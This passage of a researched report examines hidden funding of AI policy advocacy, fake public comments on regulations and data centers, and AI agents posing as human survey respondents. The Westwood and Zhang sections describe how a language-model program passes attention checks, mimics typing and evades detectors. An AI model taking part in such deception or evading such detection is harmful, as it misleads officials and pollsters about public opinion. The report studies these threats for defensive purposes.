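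Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reports similar payments on the political right. Philip Dowdell followed the tracking links in posts on X and identified more than 80 influencers who had probably been paid to promote articles about AI. The links led to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays influencers for results such as clicks. Nearly all the posts lacked disclosure, although one was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. Urban Legend declined to comment.

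Dowdell found at least two dozen AI campaigns of this kind. Many promoted chip sales to China, while others attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke", so the industry wasn't all on the same side. Only three of the articles argued for caution about AI. The tracking links are good evidence of who organised the posts, but they usually don't reveal the client.

### What American law requires sponsors to disclose

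What the public can learn about a political message in the United States depends on who pays for it and whether it mentions a candidate.

| Message | What the public can usually learn |
|---|---|
| A super PAC's advertisement about a candidate | The committee's name, its donors and how much it spent |
| A nonprofit's advertisement about AI policy | The nonprofit's name, but not its donors |
| An influencer's paid post about AI policy | Often only what the influencer chooses to reveal |

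Super PACs report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission. Build American AI is instead a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which can campaign on policy without naming its donors. People often call money from undisclosed donors "dark money". If a donor gives $1 million to a nonprofit that passes it to a super PAC, the super PAC's report may show only the nonprofit's name.

The rules also leave a gap for influencers. Consumer protection rules require them to disclose payment when they endorse a product, but not when they give opinions about public policy. Election rules mostly don't apply to a video that mentions no candidate. Strahle's label may therefore have disclosed more than the law required, though it left out the most important fact.

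Leading the Future, a super PAC, routed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's investigation. If the companies only passed the money on, the super PAC's disclosure reports wouldn't show who finally received it. A watchdog group alleges that the arrangement broke the disclosure rules. Leading the Future didn't reply to Sledge's request for comment.

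### Who pays for campaigns for stricter rules

An AI company also backs Public First. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action. WYSU (2026) reports that the company didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while vast sums went to opponents of regulation. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since rules it already meets could cost its rivals more than they cost Anthropic.

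Anthropic stipulated that its donations couldn't be spent on elections. This condition probably limits their effect on elections less than it seems to. Suppose a nonprofit had planned to spend $5 million from other donors on educating the public. If it then receives $20 million that it may use only for education, it can move the $5 million to elections without breaking the condition. There is no evidence that Public First Action did this, but outsiders would find it hard to tell because the group doesn't disclose its donors. The public knows about Anthropic's $20 million because the company announced it.

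The two networks also disagree less than their advertisements suggest. Both accept some safeguards and want to protect children online. They mainly disagree about whether federal law should override state laws.

Advocacy groups also pay for some of the polls that politicians read. The Future of Life Institute, for example, commissioned the widely quoted survey on pausing AI and put its own name on it, so readers could take its aims into account. The institute disclosed that its largest gift, cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021, came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum.

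Several of the investigators who exposed the industry's campaigns, including the Midas Project and Tech Oversight, want stricter rules. This gives them a reason to look harder for covert campaigns by AI companies than by their own allies. Industry examples may outnumber others partly because more people were looking for them.

Hunt told WIRED that "dark money doomer groups" had spent millions on misinformation. He is right about the dark money in that Public First Action hides its donors in the same way as Build American AI. But in that comment he named no group and gave no example of misinformation, and a group that hides its donors can still make accurate claims about AI.

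*China Spending Billions to Stop AI, Data Centers in U.S* (Bond, 2026) reports the claims of Sam Lyman, a former adviser to the US Treasury secretary, who blames the calls for moratoriums on Chinese state media, on nonprofits funded by an American in Shanghai with ties to the Communist Party, and on more than $2 billion from foreign billionaires. The headline attributes the spending to China, but the article says only that China "may" be funding a campaign. Lyman's total also doesn't show how much of the money went to work on data centers. For example, a foreign donor could have given millions to an environmental group to protect forests, years before the group took any interest in data centers.

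### Calling real opponents foreign

In the spring of 2026, hundreds of people protested in Box Elder County, Utah, against the approval of the Stratos Project, a planned 40,000-acre data center development. Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian television personality and the project's lead investor, said he had "irrefutable" evidence that the organisers were "proxies for the Chinese government". He later said he had "no evidence" for this, as Richards recounts, and he now faces a defamation lawsuit.

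O'Leary may have believed that China was behind the protests. But he also told the public that he had proof, which gave people good reason to take the accusation more seriously.

The same theory has spread among wealthy technology investors without much evidence. On the podcast *All-In*, the fund manager Gavin Baker said it was starting to seem as if there might be a campaign funded by the Chinese Communist Party, according to WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*. The story also notes that there is some Chinese influence in the debate. This helps make the accusation persuasive, because an investor can cite OpenAI's real findings about fake accounts when blaming China for a protest that had nothing to do with those accounts.

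Members of Congress have made a similar unsupported inference. In June, a House committee asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing on foreign propaganda against data centers. Walker reports that the committee's letter cited an estimate that opposition campaigns had delayed or obstructed about $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia. That estimate covers opposition in general, so it can't show how much of the delay foreign governments caused.

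Showing that a protest is fake requires evidence about the protesters, such as proof that they don't live in the area or that someone hired them. Finding the same argument on a Chinese account isn't enough, because the account may have copied it from the protesters. The same caution applies to The Midas Project's finding that more than 400 fake accounts defended Nvidia, because many real people own Nvidia shares and oppose export controls.

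A false accusation can mislead officials even if it changes nobody's opinion of data centers. A county commissioner who believed O'Leary might have dismissed hundreds of her own voters as foreign agents and not discovered the mistake until the next election.

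## False signals of opinion: fake comments and machine-answered surveys

Fake comments and survey answers can lead officials to misread public opinion and do something most people oppose, even if no citizen has changed their mind. Investigators have found fake comments in several American consultations, including one on a data center, but they can rarely tell how many comments were fake or whether the fake ones changed the outcome. Machine-written answers have also got into online surveys, but no one is known to have used them to rig a published poll about AI.

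### Officials who misjudge voters

Officials often misjudge public opinion even when no one is manipulating it. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2018) surveyed 3,765 American politicians and compared what they thought their constituents wanted with what those constituents actually wanted. Politicians in both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies on nine issues in 2012 and 2014, with Republicans accounting for much of the error.

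Later research also finds that elites misjudge the public, but not that they usually err in a conservative direction. A researcher interviewed by the Niskanen Center described a large "false consensus effect", in which elites believe the public thinks as they do. If that holds for AI, a legislator who is excited about the technology will tend to assume her voters are too. No one seems to have tested this for AI yet.

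Officials may also judge opinion by who contacts them. Duck of Minerva (2019), a blog on world politics, suggests that leaders may listen to the loudest voices instead of consulting surveys. More polling wouldn't help leaders who do this, and a fake campaign could easily mislead them.

### Eighteen million fake comments

In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for public comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster service. It received more than 22 million comments. The New York attorney general's office later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021).

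A $4.2 million campaign for repeal produced 8.5 million of the fake comments, at about 50 cents each. Common Dreams (2021) reports that the money went through Broadband for America, a nonprofit whose members include AT&T and Comcast. The campaign hired marketing firms to recruit supporters with gift cards and prize draws, but nearly all the firms invented people's responses. Fake comments appeared on both sides of the debate, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021).

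The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, though her report criticised them for ignoring red flags, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. The companies may have been deceived too, but a client who mainly wants a large number of comments has little reason to ask where they came from.

The fake comments probably didn't cause the repeal, because the FCC's chairman already favoured it. The attorney general's report concluded that the comments gave the repeal "cover". Three of the marketing firms agreed to pay $4.4 million, roughly what the campaign had cost, but only about four years after the consultation.

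### Southern California's air regulator

Language models let a fake campaign word every letter differently with little effort, which removes one of the easier ways to spot it. The best-known suspected case involves the agency that regulates air quality in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025, its board voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas heaters and encouraged electric ones. The agency had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda get fewer than ten.

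Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the comments came through CiviClick, which advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm that represents the parent company of the region's gas utility. He didn't answer questions about who had paid for the campaign.

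The agency's staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders, and five replied. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, two confirmed their letters and three knew nothing about them. Five replies are too few to reliably estimate the share of letters that were fake. Even if those five people were typical, it could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They may not have been typical, since someone who discovers a letter she didn't send has more reason to reply. Staff also found several messages that came from one CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people, and an email that thanked the agency's chief for opposing a rule the agency had written.

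CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies that the company used AI in this campaign, but confirms that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. He had earlier said that the company approached more than half a million people in the region. If so, only about 4% of them would have had to send a letter to produce the total, which is believable. The evidence shows that some letters were false, but not that most were, or that AI wrote them.

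Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the letters almost certainly influenced the board. Klink also said they made a "massive difference", but a consultant has a business reason to say that. The board was also under pressure from a federal prosecutor, who had threatened to challenge any penalties on gas appliances in court. Still, the vote was so close that one member changing sides would have produced a tie. In March 2026, state lawmakers asked for an investigation, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026), a press release from the Sierra Club, which had supported the rules.

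### Seventeen thousand comments on a data center

The clearest case involving AI infrastructure is Project Jupiter, an Oracle campus in New Mexico that needs an air quality permit for its fuel cells. In June 2026, residents of three cities said that letters supporting the permit had appeared in their names after canvassers for the project approached them (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico residents say their names used without permission*). On 3 July, someone filed a supportive comment in the name of an Albuquerque city councilor who opposes the project, according to the City of Albuquerque's *City Councilor Tammy Fiebelkorn Statement on Falsely Attributed Comments* (2026).

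Oracle replied that the allegations concerned a small number of comments. In its *Project Jupiter Statement* (2026), a vice president said those Oracle had finished reviewing were genuine and came from residents who shared a name with someone else. He added that the project's website had also forwarded hundreds of comments opposing the project.

The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, then had his office analyse all 17,419 comments. Bowling (2026) reports the findings in *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments*.

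| Comments | Number | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| The same letter supporting the project | 10,000 to 10,600 | About 9,000 internet addresses, most of which sent one each |
| Other comments, mostly against the permit | About 4,700 | 17 internet addresses |
| Comments in the names of officials and organisations | 22 | One computer |

These groups make up roughly 85% of all comments. By August, people had reported only about 42 comments to the regulator as possibly fraudulent, according to Source NM's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026).

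Many of the suspicious comments could still be genuine. Thousands of real supporters, each pressing a button on the project's website at home, would produce one identical letter from each address. It is harder to explain why most of them gave phone numbers from outside New Mexico. On the other side, thousands of letters from a few addresses could come from an environmental group forwarding its members' letters through its own server, or from one person with a simple program. The 22 comments from one computer are the strongest evidence of fraud, because several of the officials named in them told Torrez they hadn't written or authorised them.

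Torrez acknowledged that his letter "does not establish who is responsible for any particular comment". He isn't neutral, having challenged the federal review of the project's gas pipeline about a week earlier, but his analysis casts doubt on comments from both sides. He asked the regulator to set the flagged comments aside, mark them as unverified and consider reopening the consultation if nobody could verify them. The permit's timetable was still unsettled on 30 October, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026). Nobody has shown that AI wrote any of the comments, and one letter can be copied thousands of times without AI.

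### A program that passes as a person

AI can also answer some of the polls that officials might turn to when they distrust their mail. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that takes online surveys while posing as an invented American. A language model chooses the answers, and the program can type them with plausible pauses and spelling mistakes.

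Pollsters use attention checks to catch careless people and simple bots. Westwood's program failed 10 of 6,000 such checks. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, the program always typed 17. Completing tasks too hard for most people, such as quoting the Constitution exactly, would also have exposed the program, but it declined 97.7% of them.

Adding one sentence to the program's instructions could reverse its answers. It named China as America's main military rival 86.3% of the time without the added sentence, and 11.7% of the time when Westwood told it never to give answers that were negative toward China.

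A few such answers can change who leads a close poll. Suppose that in a survey of 1,000 people, 505 support a moratorium on data centers and 495 oppose it. Someone then replaces randomly chosen respondents with programs that always answer "oppose". Replacing a supporter cuts the moratorium's lead by two, while replacing an opponent doesn't change it. Each program therefore cuts the lead by about one on average, so ten programs can be enough to put the opponents ahead.

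| Real result among 1,000 people | Lead | False answers needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5% to 49.5% | 10 | 10 |
| 52% to 48% | 40 | 39 |
| 60% to 40% | 200 | 167 |

Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 false answers would have changed which candidate was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. The polls had about 1,600 respondents on average.

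Many results about AI are so lopsided that they are much harder to reverse with false answers. Reversing the AI Policy Institute's result in favour of mandatory safety standards over no regulation would take more than 400 false answers. But about 20 could reverse the narrow majority for international coordination in the Fox News poll, if someone could get them into the sample. A smaller number could exaggerate a trend without reversing any majority.

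### How many survey answers come from machines

Westwood didn't test whether his program could join a commercial survey panel and keep its account there. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that this would be much harder than completing one survey, because the better panels track each member's identity, devices and past answers. The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. The objection is a good one, though one of the five authors works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it.

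Westwood's trials also mostly skipped the part of the program that imitates human typing, to save time. The 99.8% pass rate therefore measures how convincing the answers were, not whether the program entered them as a person would.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested 12 ways of detecting AI on 211 people who took a survey in person and on a range of AI agents. The most effective was checking how respondents typed, for example whether they typed unusually fast or evenly. The five best tests together caught every agent that worked without human help, except one whose designer knew the tests in advance, and wrongly flagged 2.4% of the people.

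The researchers then ran the survey on seven online platforms. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 41% of respondents failed at least one of the five tests, compared with 6% on Prolific, which was not significantly different from the rate among people tested in person. Some of those who failed may have been people who pasted in text. At Verasight, which ran the June poll on AI safety, 8.6% failed. Even if machines had given that share of the poll's answers, they couldn't have reversed the government's large lead over AI companies.

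The agent that escaped detection took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1. It would lose money for anyone using it to collect survey payments, but someone who wants to distort a poll may accept that loss, and 50 false responses would cost only about $312. Getting 50 accounts into the sample and learning the tests beforehand would be harder than paying for the responses.

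The closest thing to a documented case of machine answers distorting opinion about AI comes from a question in the same survey about how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Respondents who failed the tests rated this 2.47 on average, compared with 1.04 among those who passed. On Mechanical Turk, this made the average answer significantly more favourable to AI than the average among people tested in person. The difference was no longer significant when the flagged answers were removed. There is no sign that anyone intended this, and the question wasn't about public policy.

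Prolific paid for a study that found less of a problem, in which fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies seemed to be machine-written, compared with 16% at Mechanical Turk. Westwood pointed out that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outsiders examine its detection tool, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

People who cheat may be a bigger problem for online surveys than machines. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an international trade in survey accounts. People buy the accounts to answer questions for money, in a language they may barely speak. Careless answers like these add noise but are less likely than a planned attack to favour one side.

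Survey firms have mostly responded by defending their own checks. Days after Westwood's paper came out, Verasight's *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025) described checks such as comparing respondents with public records and verifying their phone numbers. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. The American Association for Public Opinion Research published guidance and a disclosure tool in *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research*, a task force report by Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026).

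### Identity checks and anonymous speech

The easiest way to check a comment is to ask the supposed sender whether they wrote it. New Mexico's regulator began doing this in August 2026, with an automatic email that lets people confirm a comment or report that they didn't write it. This works only if the impostor uses the victim's real email address.

Stricter checks, such as requiring an official identity document, would stop most impersonation but also deter some people with something useful to say. An engineer may stay silent about false emissions figures if her employer could learn her name, and an immigrant may not want to give a government agency his address. An agency could verify people privately and publish their comments without names, but commenters would have to trust it not to leak their names or hand them over in a lawsuit.

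Westwood says in Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) that "the technology exists to verify real human participation" in surveys, but his paper is more cautious. It compares such checks to those adult websites use to verify age, and warns that they raise privacy concerns, especially in surveys on sensitive topics. They also can't guarantee that the person who passes the check is the one who answers the questions.

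### Random samples and citizens' assemblies

Pollsters can avoid most fake respondents by inviting people chosen at random from a list of addresses, because a program can't volunteer for such a survey. Westwood thinks these samples are probably immune to the attack he describes. Someone who receives an invitation could still ask a chatbot for the answers, but that would affect one response instead of hundreds.

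A random sample of 600 residents would estimate a county's opinion to within about four percentage points, if those who reply are typical. It costs much more and takes longer than an online panel, which may rule it out for a small council. It protects anonymity fairly well, since officials need to see only the totals. But most residents get no say, and those sampled count equally whether they would live next to the data center or thirty miles away.

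In a citizens' assembly, as in a deliberative poll, residents chosen partly at random question experts, but assembly members meet for several days and make recommendations. Fake participants are almost impossible because everyone meets in person, and the members learn far more about the subject than survey respondents do. But the organisers have to pay for people's time, those who can spare several days may differ from those who can't, and members can't easily stay anonymous. An assembly can still be manipulated, because whoever picks the experts can influence the result. Its recommendations show what people think after studying a subject, so they may be a poor guide to how the rest of the public will vote.

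### Weighing arguments instead of counting letters

Officials can also judge comments only by their content and ignore how many they receive. If one letter shows that a developer underestimated a data center's emissions, it should count for more than 10,000 copies of a letter praising the project, regardless of who wrote it. This approach protects anonymous speech better than any identity check.

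Staff would need about 580 hours to read the 17,419 comments on Project Jupiter at two minutes each. Software that grouped the copies of the supporters' letter could cut that to about 250 hours. But a campaign could use AI to write thousands of letters too different to group, each with a plausible technical objection that would take an expert an hour to check.

Ignoring the number of comments also discards real information. If 5,000 residents objected, an elected official would want to know, and would probably count the letters regardless of the procedure. A regulator could survey a random sample to estimate how many people object, and use the comments, signed or not, to find out why. If it can't afford a survey, it could at least phone a few hundred of the supposed senders before telling its board how many people oppose a plan.
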